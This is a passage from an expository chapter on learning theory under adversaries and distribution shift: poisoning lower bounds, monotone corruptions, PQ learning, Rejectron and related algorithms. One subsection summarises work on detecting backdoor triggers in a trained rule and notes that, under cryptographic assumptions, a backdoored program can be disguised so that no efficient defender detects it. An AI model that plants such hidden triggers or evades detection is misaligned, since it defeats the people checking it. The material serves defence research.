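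- If F rises by 0.5 or more, divide the interval into ten steps of width 0.02. F rises by at least 0.05 over one of them. When the true bias is in the middle of that step, poisoning causes an excess error of at least 0.025.

For general α, the interval extends √α on either side of one half, and the excess error is at least √α/4. (Shifting the bias by α can take slightly more than αn changes, so the full proof shifts it by α/2, which lowers the bound by a factor of √2.) The argument does not use the number of tosses, because the inequalities hold for any function F.

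A deterministic learner does far worse. Suppose it predicts the majority label among all n = 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. In about 95% of samples, the number of 1s is within 100 of 5,000. The adversary may change 100 tosses, so in those samples it can make either label the majority. The learner is wrong about 98% of the time, whereas always predicting the same label would be wrong only half the time.

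Other deterministic learners have the same weakness. Any learner whose prediction depends on the data must, at some bias, predict 1 on about half of the samples and 0 on the rest. Nearly every sample is then within a small multiple of √n changes of one that produces the opposite prediction. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues showed that an adversary with a budget of order 1/√n can therefore drive the error close to 1. This problem does not arise when the original labels are correct, because each input always has the same label and the adversary must erase or outnumber that input's examples instead of reversing a narrow majority.

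Randomness helps by making F less steep. The learner can pick about 1/α tosses at random and follow their majority. With α = 0.01 and 101 tosses, the adversary has altered about one of them on average, and changing one toss reverses the majority of 101 fair tosses in about 8% of cases. A sample of this size still identifies the likelier label unless p is within about √α of one half, where choosing the wrong label adds little error. The excess error is therefore of order √α, which matches the lower bound.

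### From one coin to d coins, and to every class

Now take d shattered points, each with probability 1/d and its own bias. Each point receives about n/d of the examples. An adversary who knows the test point can make all αn changes there, altering a fraction dα of its labels. Replacing α by dα in the bound for one coin gives √(dα). If d = 10 and α = 0.001, the adversary can alter 1% of the labels at the test point, as in the calculation above.

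This reduction has a gap. The adversary chooses the biases before it sees the test case, and if they follow a pattern, the learner could work out one coin's bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore draw each bias independently from a fixed distribution that is hard for every learner. Because the draws are independent, the other coins give no information about the test coin. In the example, the distribution chooses one of the two end points, 0.4 or 0.6, with probability one half, and otherwise one of the ten midpoints 0.41, 0.43, …, 0.59. If F rises by R between the end points, the average excess error is at least R/20 over the midpoints and equals (1 − R)/10 over the end points. Every learner's expected excess error is therefore at least half the sum of these, which is smallest at R = 1, where it is 0.025.

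The same construction shows that one fixed distribution can stay hard as the sample grows. Without poisoning, the biases had to move closer to one half as n increased. Here the twelve candidate biases do not depend on n, so ten coins have only 12¹⁰ possible combinations. For any given learner and each n, at least one combination forces an excess error of order √(dα). Since there are finitely many combinations, at least one must do so for infinitely many n, and therefore at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

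Chornomaz and colleagues use a randomized learner to match the lower bound for a general class. For a finite class of M rules, it picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−t · training error), where t = √(ln M/α). Altering a fraction α of the sample changes any training error by at most α, so it changes each probability by a factor of at most e^(2tα). The predictions are therefore stable, and the average training error is still within √(α ln M) of the best. For an infinite class, the learner takes a small random subsample of about √(d/(4α)) examples and keeps one rule for each pattern of labels that the class produces on it. When dα is small, the adversary has probably altered none of these examples.

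The resulting guarantee for α < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/α is an excess error of at most 36√(dα) · ln(e/(dα)), which is below 1 only when dα is less than about four in a million. The proved lower bound for large n is √(dα)/36, or about 0.009 at d = 10 and α = 0.01. The true excess error for the running example could therefore be far from the 0.32 in the table, though its growth with d and α is known up to the logarithmic factor.

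The learner does not need to keep its random choices secret. It can draw one number r between 0 and 1, publish it, and predict 1 whenever the probability of predicting 1 is at least r. Once r is known, the learner is deterministic and, like any other deterministic learner, has a vulnerable bias. But nature's distribution was fixed before r was drawn, so it is unlikely to have that bias. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that an adversary who sees r gains nothing over one who does not.

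### Extra examples with correct labels

An adversary can harm a learner without altering or mislabelling any examples. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) describes a monotone model in which the adversary looks at n clean examples, adds others of its choice with correct labels, and shuffles the sample. The adversary does not see the test case, which is a fresh draw from the original distribution. Something similar can happen without ill intent when someone inspects a data set and then collects more examples to complement it.

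The main example uses a class of rules with VC dimension 1. There are 2n ordinary inputs, all equally likely, and each has a twin that never occurs naturally. The true rule labels everything 0. Every other rule in the class assigns 1 to one ordinary input and its twin, and 0 to everything else. For each ordinary input in the clean sample, the adversary adds the twin, correctly labelled 0.

In the one-inclusion graph, edges join patterns that differ at one point. The learner gives each edge a direction, and an edge pointing away from the true pattern is a mistake. Without the twins, the all-zero pattern has an edge for every input in the sample and one for the test input. At most one of these may point away from it, so the learner is almost always right. With the twins, a rule that assigns 1 to a sampled input differs from the all-zero pattern at two points, so no edge joins them. If the test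 input is new, only its edge remains. That edge may point either way, so a learner that chooses at random among the permitted directions is wrong half the time. The test input is new with probability at least 1/2, so the expected error is at least 1/4, compared with at most 1/(n + 1) on clean data.

The proof for clean data relied on each of the n + 1 examples being equally likely to be the test case. That condition fails here because the test input is the only ordinary input without a twin. If the adversary has to choose its additions before seeing the clean sample, the n + 1 clean examples are again equally likely to be the test case, and the one-inclusion learner's expected error is still at most d/(n + 1), however many examples the adversary adds.

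The guarantee for ERM holds even when the adversary sees the sample. A rule that fits all the examples also fits the clean ones, so the double-sample bound still applies. In the running example, about 29,000 clean examples are enough for any ERM learner, whatever the adversary adds. The smaller figure of 3,392 for a support vector machine does not apply here, because its proof requires independent examples.

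Majority votes of ERM rules lose their advantage over ERM when an adversary can add training examples. The proofs of that advantage rely on rules trained on different parts of the sample making different mistakes. Larsen and colleagues let the adversary add an input that identifies d points missing from the clean sample, and they construct an ERM learner that mislabels exactly those points whenever its training set contains this input. A few copies of the input reach most of the training subsets, so the rules trained on them make the same mistakes, and so does the majority vote. The expected error of Hanneke's learner, bagging and the majority of three is then of order (d/n) · ln(n/d), the same as for ERM. This ERM learner is artificial, but a similar construction works when ERM picks a consistent rule at random.

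It is still unknown whether any learner can achieve order d/n against this adversary. For partial classes, where ERM can fail even on clean data, it is also unknown whether any learner can bring the error to zero as the number of clean examples grows.

### Backdoors in a finished rule

An attacker who controls the whole training process can supply a rule that behaves well almost everywhere but gives a different answer on a secret input, the trigger. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when a defender who receives the rule can recognise the trigger as it arrives. They require the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger, since otherwise the attacker could pick an input on which the original rule already gave the desired answer. With unlimited computation, the VC dimension of the class essentially determines whether detection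 is possible, much as it does for learning. The defence adapts the voting method for targeted poisoning. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect rule, trains many rules on separate batches, and raises an alarm if their vote on the incoming input differs from the suspect rule's answer. When computation is limited, every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defensible, but some efficiently defensible classes are not efficiently learnable. For general programs of polynomial size, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can disguise the rule so that no efficient defender detects the trigger.

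## When test data come from another distribution

Every guarantee so far concerns error on P, the distribution the original training examples came from. Suppose ERM has learned a rule with 1% error on P from 29,000 correctly labelled examples. If the test distribution Q puts all its probability on inputs this rule misclassifies, the error on Q is 100%. An adversary needs only one such input, which it can submit repeatedly. More data from P make these inputs rarer under P, but the adversary can still force 100% error as long as one remains.

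The double-sample proof pools two samples and splits the pool at random. This step requires every example to be equally likely to land in either half, so the proof fails when one sample comes from P and the other from Q.

Shift also happens without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that systems trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because their training data contained none. In the simplest case, called covariate shift, the same rule f determines the labels under P and Q, and only the distribution of inputs changes. Even then, if every training patient has reading 1 and every test patient has reading 8, a learner cannot determine the label at 8 from any number of training examples.

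### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

One remedy is to assume that P and Q overlap, so that P(x) ≥ C·Q(x) for some C > 0 and every input x. A rule's error on Q is then at most 1/C times its error on P. In the running example (d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) with C = 1/2, the learner must reach an error of 0.5% on P. With the majority vote of one-inclusion rules, this takes about 26,400 examples instead of 13,200, and no test data. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that the bound can be meaningless if no rule fits P well. With L\* = 0.08 and C = 1/2, for example, the bound on the error on Q is never below 16%.

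Overlap is much less useful if the class fits Q perfectly but not P. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that for every finite set X of inputs there is a class of VC dimension 1 with the following property. Even if C is at least 1/2 and some rule in the class has no error on Q, no learner can guarantee error ε with failure probability δ when the labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples together number fewer than

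√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|), for ε + δ < 1/2.

With a million possible inputs, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 938 examples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it is more than 10¹¹⁷.

A class with only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", illustrates the difficulty. Let P be uniform on a million inputs, half of them labelled 1 with no recognisable pattern, and let Q be uniform on either the inputs labelled 1 or those labelled 0. Then C = 1/2, and one of the two rules is perfect on Q. To find out which, the learner essentially needs an input that appears in both samples. With 400 labelled examples from P and 400 unlabelled ones from Q, the expected number of matches is 400 × 400/1,000,000 = 0.16. The learner therefore usually has to guess, and half the time its guess is wrong on nearly all of Q. Ben-David and Urner also give settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled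 ones from Q, and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

Checking the overlap from data is no easier. Goldwasser and colleagues note that with fewer than about √|X| examples, a learner cannot tell whether P and Q are identical or have no inputs in common. A popular method, reweighting, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

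A different assumption concerns only differences between P and Q that the class can detect. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. For thresholds, if readings are uniform from 0 to 100 in training and from 1 to 101 in testing, the discrepancy is 0.01. Let g\* be the rule in the class with the smallest total error on the two distributions, σ on P and τ on Q. For any rule g in the class,

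L_Q(g) ≤ Pr_Q[g ≠ g\*] + τ
≤ Pr_P[g ≠ g\*] + disc + τ
≤ L_P(g) + disc + σ + τ.

The discrepancy does not depend on the labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a sampling error of 4√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) for m unlabelled examples from each distribution. In the running example, this error falls to 0.01 when m is about 60 million. Estimating σ + τ is a greater obstacle because it requires labels from Q.

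We cannot drop either the discrepancy or σ + τ. If all training patients have reading 1 and all test patients have reading 8, some threshold labels both readings correctly, so σ + τ = 0, but the discrepancy is 1 and the label at 8 remains unknown. Now let P be uniform on the even numbers from 1 to 1,000 and Q on the odd ones. The discrepancy for thresholds is only 0.002. But if f labels every even number 0, it could label the odd numbers all 0 or all 1, and the training data would be the same in both cases.

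A few labelled examples from Q can resolve such ambiguities. The learner can then minimise a weighted sum of its mistakes on the labelled samples from P and Q. According to the survey, the best weight depends on A, which is the sum of the discrepancy, σ + τ and the sampling error. Once there are about d/A² labelled examples from Q, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the data from P. With d = 10 and A = 0.05, that is about 4,000 examples.

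Smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs usually share a label, can also help. If the training and test distributions overlap, the learner can give each test input the label of its nearest training example. Ben-David's slides give an error bound for this method with a term proportional to n^(−1/(k+1)) for n training examples and k measurements per input. With nine measurements, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many examples.

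*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) replaces the worst case with an average over possible problems, weighted by the learner's prior knowledge. Even unlimited data determine only P, Q and the labels of inputs that occur under P. How well the learner can label other inputs depends on that prior knowledge.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues allow P and Q to differ arbitrarily but let the learner abstain. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a rule h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and rejects every input outside S. A PQ learner must guarantee, for every P, every Q and every f in the class, that with probability at least 1 − δ

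Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The first term is the rejection rate on P, and the second is the error on Q, measured as a fraction of all test examples, including the rejected ones. If the learner rejects 90% of Q and errs on 1% of Q, it is wrong on 10% of the test examples it accepts.

Abstention is necessary because the training data may not determine the labels of some test inputs, as with reading 8 above. Unlabelled test examples are necessary because without them the learner has no information about where Q concentrates. Suppose the class consists of intervals on a line and every training label is 0. The true interval could be a tiny one around any unseen input, and Q could lie entirely inside it. A learner that had to choose S without test data would therefore have to reject every unseen input. If the inputs are continuous measurements, it would reject nearly all future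 examples, even those from P.

No useful limit on the rejection rate under Q holds in general, because Q may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, though this bound can be very loose. Suppose the training data cover 100 species of mushroom equally, and the test data are split equally among nine of those species and one new one. The total variation distance is 0.91, but a learner that rejects none of the known species rejects at most 10% of the test data.

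Abstaining more often on some groups of people than on others can do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks such as classifying people's gender from photographs, where a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces might abstain mainly on dark-skinned ones. They recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning for the task.

### Rejectron on a line

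The algorithm Rejectron turns ERM into a PQ learner. It looks for other rules that fit the training data equally well but label many test examples differently.

1. Run ERM on the labelled training data to get a rule h, and accept all inputs at first.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test examples.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the whole test sample, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs still accepted.

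Suppose the training readings are 1, 2, …, 20, all labelled 0, and h predicts 0 everywhere. Of 20 test readings, eight lie between 4 and 5, three lie between 12 and 13, and the other nine lie in nine different gaps. Set ε = 0.1, which tolerates disagreement on two test examples. An interval that agrees with h on the training data contains no training reading, so any test examples inside it lie in one gap.

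In the first round, c is an interval covering the eight readings between 4 and 5. It disagrees with h on 40% of the test sample, so Rejectron rejects that interval. In the second round, it rejects an interval covering the three readings between 12 and 13. In the third, no remaining candidate disagrees with h on more than one test example, so the algorithm stops. If the true interval fits in one of the gaps, h makes at most one mistake on the accepted test examples.

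Positive training examples reduce the number of competing intervals. If readings 9, 10 and 11 had label 1 and h were the interval from 9 to 11, a competing interval could only extend into the gaps on either side. Rejectron would reject points in such an extension only if the two gaps held more than two test examples in total.

An existing ERM routine can carry out step 2 on an artificial data set that contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each accepted test example, with the opposite label to h's. In the example, disagreeing with h on one training reading would add 21 mistakes, while disagreeing on all 20 test readings would remove only 20. The minimiser therefore agrees with h on every training reading.

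A variant called URejectron uses no labels. It looks for two rules that agree on all training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It works with any separately trained classifier, even one with more than two labels, but it may reject more than necessary and requires a more powerful form of ERM.

### The letter-recognition experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. A random forest misclassified 3.6% of fresh images from P, and a small neural network misclassified 1.3%.

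They built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the adversarial set came from eight misclassified images, one per letter. Each was repeated 3,000 times, with the brightness of one pixel changed by at most 4 out of 256. The other half of the natural set was capital letters.

The experiment used the simplest version of URejectron, with a single round. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects the images that look most like test images. With a suitable cut-off, it rejected few images from P and misclassified few of the accepted images in both test sets.

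They compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but does not use unlabelled test images.

| Test data | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Ordinary and capital letters | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Ordinary and adversarial letters | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The 76.78% probably refers to the adversarial images alone, since only half of the last test set was adversarial. SelectiveNet performed well on capitals because each one looks unusual on its own. A repeated image does not, so the repetition can be detected only by looking at the test set as a whole. The experiment does not show how the method performs against an adversary who tries to avoid such obvious clusters.

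### Errors plus rejections of order √(d/n)

With correct labels, Rejectron's guarantee has a short proof.

**Errors on the test sample.** The true rule f agrees with h on every training example, so f is always among the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, every candidate, including f, disagrees with h on at most εn accepted test examples, where n is the size of the whole test sample. So h makes at most εn mistakes on the accepted examples. This holds for any test sample, even one that an adversary chose after seeing h.

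**Rejections on P.** Every candidate agrees with h on the training data, so Rejectron never rejects a training example. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and at most 2/ε rules determine the rejected region. Now pool the training inputs with n fresh inputs from P. By Sauer's lemma, each rule has at most about (2n)ᵈ patterns on the pool, so there are at most (2n)^(2d/ε) patterns of rejection. If a pattern rejects rn inputs, the chance that all of them land in the fresh half is at most 2^(−rn). With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejected share of the fresh inputs is therefore at most

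(1/n) · ((2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

A smaller ε means fewer errors but allows more rounds, and each round can add rejections. Ignoring the small term with δ, the two bounds are equal when ε = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n), so both are of order √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

In the running example, this argument keeps errors plus rejections on the given test sample below 0.01 with about 20 million labelled training examples and as many unlabelled test examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, on future examples from Q, the error is at most 2ε and the rejection rate at most ε, where ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n. That takes about 140 million examples of each kind. The number of examples grows as d/ε², as in the agnostic setting, even though every label is correct.

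### Why the rate cannot be lower in general

Suppose each function in the class equals 1 at exactly one integer, so d = 1, and the learner has n = 200 training examples. Let P be uniform on the integers 1 to 1,600 and Q uniform on the first 40, which we call the suspect points. The true function equals 1 at a random suspect point. If we ignore, for now, the points already seen, the learner has three choices.

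- Rejecting all 40 suspect points costs 40/1,600 = 0.025 of P.
- Predicting 0 on all of them costs 1/40 = 0.025 of Q.
- Predicting 1 on all of them costs 39/40 of Q.

Rejecting the suspect points would incur less loss if there were fewer of them, and predicting 0 would incur less loss if there were more. At 40, the adversary leaves the learner no option with low loss.

The training sample contains any given suspect point with probability about 0.12. If it contains the one labelled 1, the learner knows the whole rule. Otherwise the best strategy is to reject every suspect point not yet seen. With this strategy, the expected total of errors and rejections is about 0.0195, the lowest any learner can achieve. Without shift, a one-inclusion learner has an expected error of at most 1/201, or about 0.005, on the same class. Unlabelled test examples don't help here because Q is fixed.

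For general d, let P be uniform on 8n integers and Q on the first √(8dn), with the d ones at random positions among these. With probability at least 1/2, the learner has seen at most half of the suspect points and at most half of the ones. Rejecting the unseen suspects then costs at least √(d/(32n)) of P, and predicting 0 on them costs at least as much of Q. Predicting 1 costs more. By symmetry, treating some unseen points differently from others gains nothing, so the expected total is at least

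½ · √(d/(32n)) ≈ 0.088 · √(d/n).

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For d = 10, the lower bound shows only that about 780 training examples are needed for an expected total of 0.01. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if an adversary picks the test sample after seeing the training inputs, the training and test samples must each contain at least on the order of d/ε² examples.

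Some classes, such as thresholds, avoid the slower rate. Without using unlabelled test data, the learner can reject any test reading in the gap between the highest training reading labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. It then makes no errors under any Q, and the gap's expected probability under P is at most 2/(n + 1), or about 0.01 at n = 200.

### Cleaning Massart noise first

The proof fails if even one training label is wrong, because f then disagrees with the data and may no longer be a candidate. For Massart noise, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore run ERM on N extra noisy examples from P, use the resulting rule to relabel the n training inputs, and pass the relabelled data to Rejectron.

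The relabelling has to be right on all n inputs at once. A clean error of at most δ/(2n) ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ/2. By the Massart inequality, it is enough to bring the excess error on noisy labels down to hδ/(2n), where h = 1 − 2η is the margin. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the agnostic bound for ERM at this target and obtain N of order

(d·n² + ln(1/δ))/(δ²h²).

For the running example, take n = d/ε² = 100,000 before constants, and flip probabilities of at most 0.4, so that h = 0.2. The excess error has to be 5 × 10⁻⁸, for which the agnostic bound needs on the order of 4 × 10¹⁵ examples. The ERM bound designed for Massart noise lowers this to about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ before constants. Even then, cleaning takes far more labels than PQ learning itself. (When the labels fit no rule in the class even after cleaning, a loss of order √σ can remain however large the sample.)

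### Learners that run in reasonable time

Rejectron is efficient only if ERM is. A linear rule that fits correct labels is easy to find, but step 2 runs ERM on a data set that usually no linear rule fits, and ERM on such data is NP-hard in general. Another algorithm might avoid ERM, but it would probably still be slow for linear rules. Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that PQ learning for every P is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which the learner must almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake. Researchers believe that reliable learning of linear rules on k measurements takes time exponential in √k.

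Assumptions about P make the problem easier. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) gave the first PQ learners whose running time is not exponential in k when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform binary. Their algorithm searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test sample than under P. It then rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest, since almost none of them can have come from P, and repeats until no such polynomial remains.

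This method works for classes whose rules lie between two low-degree polynomials whose squared gap is small on average under P. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) showed that a small average gap is enough, without squaring. Their algorithm first learns a rule from the training data, then compares polynomial averages separately on the inputs where that rule predicts 1 and where it predicts 0. The main gain is for DNF formulas, which predict 1 when every condition in at least one of s lists holds. For these formulas, the exponent of k in the running time falls from about √s to about log² s.

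| Training inputs | Class | Running time of PQ learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | linear rules | exponential in √k, by common belief |
| Any distribution, and the learner may query labels | linear rules | polynomial in k |
| Gaussian, correct labels | linear rules | k raised to a multiple of log(1/ε) |
| Uniform binary, constant ε | DNF formulas of size s | k raised to a multiple of log² s |
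| Uniform binary, constant ε | thresholds of quadratic polynomials | polynomial in k |

### Rejecting points and rejecting whole test sets

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a rule with error at most ε on Q. When P = Q, it must accept with high probability. Early TDS algorithms could reject a test set after a tiny shift. In 2024, Goel, Shetty and colleagues gave versions that tolerate a total variation distance of order ε between P and Q.

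A PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner by estimating how much of Q it rejects and rejecting the test set if that share is too high. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved the converse, that any efficient TDS learner that works for every P can be turned into an efficient PQ learner.

If the TDS learner accepts, its rule has small error on Q, so there is no need to reject any point. If it rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m inputs from Q from a sample of m inputs from P. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the probability of rejection changes substantially over the m replacements, so at least one replacement changes it by order 1/m. This gives a test that guesses slightly better than chance whether a single input came from P or Q.

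The PQ learner uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again within each region. It continues until nearly every input lies in a region of one of three kinds:

- The TDS learner accepts. The PQ learner uses its rule there, with error at most ε.
- The region is at least 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. The PQ learner rejects it, and all such regions together make up at most ε of P.
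- The region is at least 1/ε times as likely under P as under Q. The PQ learner may predict anything there, since such regions make up at most ε of Q.

The total error on Q is then at most about 2ε. Standard boosting, the usual way of strengthening a weak test, would not work here because it reweights the inputs. If the TDS learner accepted the reweighted data, its rule could still have a large error on Q itself. Dividing the inputs into regions avoids this problem because it keeps the relative weights within each region the same.

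Because of the equivalence, the hardness results also apply to TDS learning, where even linear rules with a margin are hard to learn without assumptions on P. Klivans and colleagues also showed that the learner can avoid this obstacle if, before receiving the test set, it can query the labels of inputs it chooses. It can then estimate the boundary directly and accept only inputs far enough from it. After a suitable change of coordinates, a substantial share of the training inputs lies that far away, and the learner repeats the procedure on the rest. This gives an efficient PQ learner for linear rules under every P and Q.

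### Imitation learning

A self-driving car makes a sequence of decisions, and one mistake can lead to situations that its training data never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. The learner sees an expert's states and actions in a training environment but only the expert's states in the test environment. For example, a car company may have full records from its own fleet but only dashcam videos from a new city. The learner may stop at any point. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

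The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, and a small set of other matching policies as validators. It follows the first policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. It uses the unlabelled test trajectories to choose the validators so that, whichever matching policy is the expert's, a validator would nearly always act differently from the first policy before the first policy departs from the expert's. The number of validators grows as 1/ε and does not depend on the number of steps.

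For a finite set of M deterministic policies, the stopping rate and the extra cost relative to the maximum possible cost are both of order √(ln M/n), up to a logarithmic factor in 1/δ. By the standard analysis, running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would take H² times as many trajectories, or 10,000 times as many for 100 steps. If the expert is stochastic, a single disagreement is weak evidence, so the learner adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total is too large. With a stochastic expert, a learner that must choose its policy from the given set can need on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples, even with only one step.

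## Why VC dimension one can still force error on shifted data

When every training label is correct, the combined rate of errors and rejections shrinks to zero as the sample grows, however much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If even a few training labels are wrong, this rate can stay above zero at every sample size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can happen with a class of VC dimension 1.

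They assume that a single rule f in the class has error at most σ on the training distribution P and at most τ on the test distribution Q. (They write η and η̃ for σ and τ.) P and Q are now distributions over labelled examples, so an input can have one label in training and another in testing. The rest is as in PQ learning, including the loss, which is the learner's errors on Q plus its rejections on P.

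The class consists of the functions equal to 1 at exactly one integer. For any σ and τ up to one half, any learner and any n, some P, Q and f meet the assumption and give

expected errors on Q + expected rejections on P ≥ max(√(σ/8), τ).

For small σ, the square root is much larger than σ. When σ = 0.0002, for example, the bound is 0.005, or 25 times σ.

### Ten rare diagnoses

Suppose σ = 0.02, τ = 0, and the inputs are skin diagnoses. One common diagnosis makes up 90% of the training photographs, and ten rare ones make up 1% each. Every training label is 0, for harmless, but one of the rare diagnoses is dangerous and the annotators mislabeled it every time. The true rule f assigns 1 only to that diagnosis, so it disagrees with 1% of the training labels, within the permitted 2%. The test photographs come from a clinic that sees only the ten rare diagnoses, all equally often, and f labels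 them correctly.

The learner has three simple options for the rare diagnoses.

| Decision on all ten | Rejections on P | Errors on Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Predict 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predict 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The data cannot help the learner choose better, however many examples it gets. Whichever diagnosis is dangerous, the training labels are all 0 and the unlabelled test photographs show all ten diagnoses equally often.

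Treating some diagnoses differently from others doesn't help either. Suppose the dangerous one is equally likely to be any of the ten. Rejecting a diagnosis adds 0.01 to the rejection rate under P. Predicting 0 on it adds 0.1 to the error under Q if it is the dangerous one, which has probability 1/10, so this also adds 0.01 on average. Predicting 1 on it adds 0.09 on average. Each diagnosis therefore adds at least 0.01 to the expected total, and any mixture of rejecting and predicting 0 has an expected total of exactly 0.1. Rejecting all ten or predicting 0 on all ten always gives 0.1, but a mixture can give more. If the learner always rejects the same five and predicts 0 on the others, the total is 0.15 when the dangerous diagnosis is among those it accepts.

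Random choices by the learner leave the average at 0.1 or more, so at least one of the ten cases costs it that much.

### The proof for any σ and τ

For general σ, let k be √(2/σ) rounded down. Each of k integers has training probability σ/2, and one more integer has the remaining probability. All training labels are 0. The test distribution is uniform on the k integers, and f equals 1 at only one of them, chosen at random. Then f has training error σ/2 and test error 0.

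Rejecting one of the k integers costs σ/2. Predicting 0 there costs 1/k² on average, because the integer has test probability 1/k and is the hidden one with probability 1/k. Since k is at most √(2/σ), this is at least σ/2. Predicting 1 costs (1/k)(1 − 1/k), which is no smaller than 1/k² because k is at least 2. The expected total is therefore at least kσ/2. Rounding down at most halves √(2/σ), so

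kσ/2 ≥ ½ · √(2/σ) · σ/2 = √(σ/8).

At σ = 0.02, the general bound is 0.05, half of what the ten diagnoses give, because it allows for a loss from rounding √(2/σ), which here is exactly 10. The construction also uses only half of the permitted σ. With seven diagnoses at 2% each, which use all of it, rejecting every diagnosis gives a loss of 0.14 and predicting 0 gives a loss of 1/7, so the loss is at least 0.14. For small σ, using all of the permitted σ raises the general bound to about √σ.

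The other part of the maximum, τ, comes from noisy test labels. Let every test example be the same input, with label 1 in a fraction τ of cases. Predicting 0 has error τ and predicting 1 has error 1 − τ, which is at least as large. The training distribution has to give this input probability at least τ, with label 0, so that rejecting it costs at least τ too. (The published proof allows any training distribution here, but if the input never occurred in training, the learner could reject it for free.)

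### Wrong labels and shift do the damage together

Neither the wrong labels nor the shift would cause a loss of 0.1 on its own. The table shows the smallest expected loss that remains in the diagnosis example as n grows without limit.

| Training labels of the dangerous diagnosis | Test photographs mixed as in training | Test photographs of the ten rare diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
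| Always wrong | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If the labels were correct, a single training photograph of the dangerous diagnosis would identify it. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ, which is below 0.01 once n reaches 230. To keep the loss from vanishing, the adversary would have to make the rare diagnoses rarer and more numerous as n grows, which is how the lower bound of order √(d/n) for correct labels arises. Wrong labels remove the only evidence of which diagnosis is dangerous, so one fixed set of ten diagnoses keeps the loss from vanishing at every n.

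The shift then multiplies the loss from the mistake by ten, because the dangerous diagnosis rises from 1% of the training photographs to 10% of the test photographs. A stronger shift would do less harm. If the clinic saw only the dangerous diagnosis, the learner could notice this and reject that diagnosis, for a loss of 0.01. The nine harmless diagnoses hide the dangerous one, and adding more of them increases the loss from rejection but makes errors rarer. The two losses balance at 1/√σ diagnoses, up to a constant.

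ERM makes no training errors, because a rule that assigns 1 to some diagnosis outside the sample fits every training label. Some rule is perfect on P and another is perfect on Q, so σ is positive only because no rule is perfect on both. The learner would need test labels to discover that.

The lower bound depends on labels that are wrong consistently, as they would be if all annotators had learned from the same mistaken textbook. If the errors instead followed Massart noise with a cap of 0.4, at least 60% of the photographs of the dangerous diagnosis would carry the label 1, so with enough examples the majority label would be correct. The loss would then go to zero, even if the true rule disagreed with as many as 40% of the training labels.

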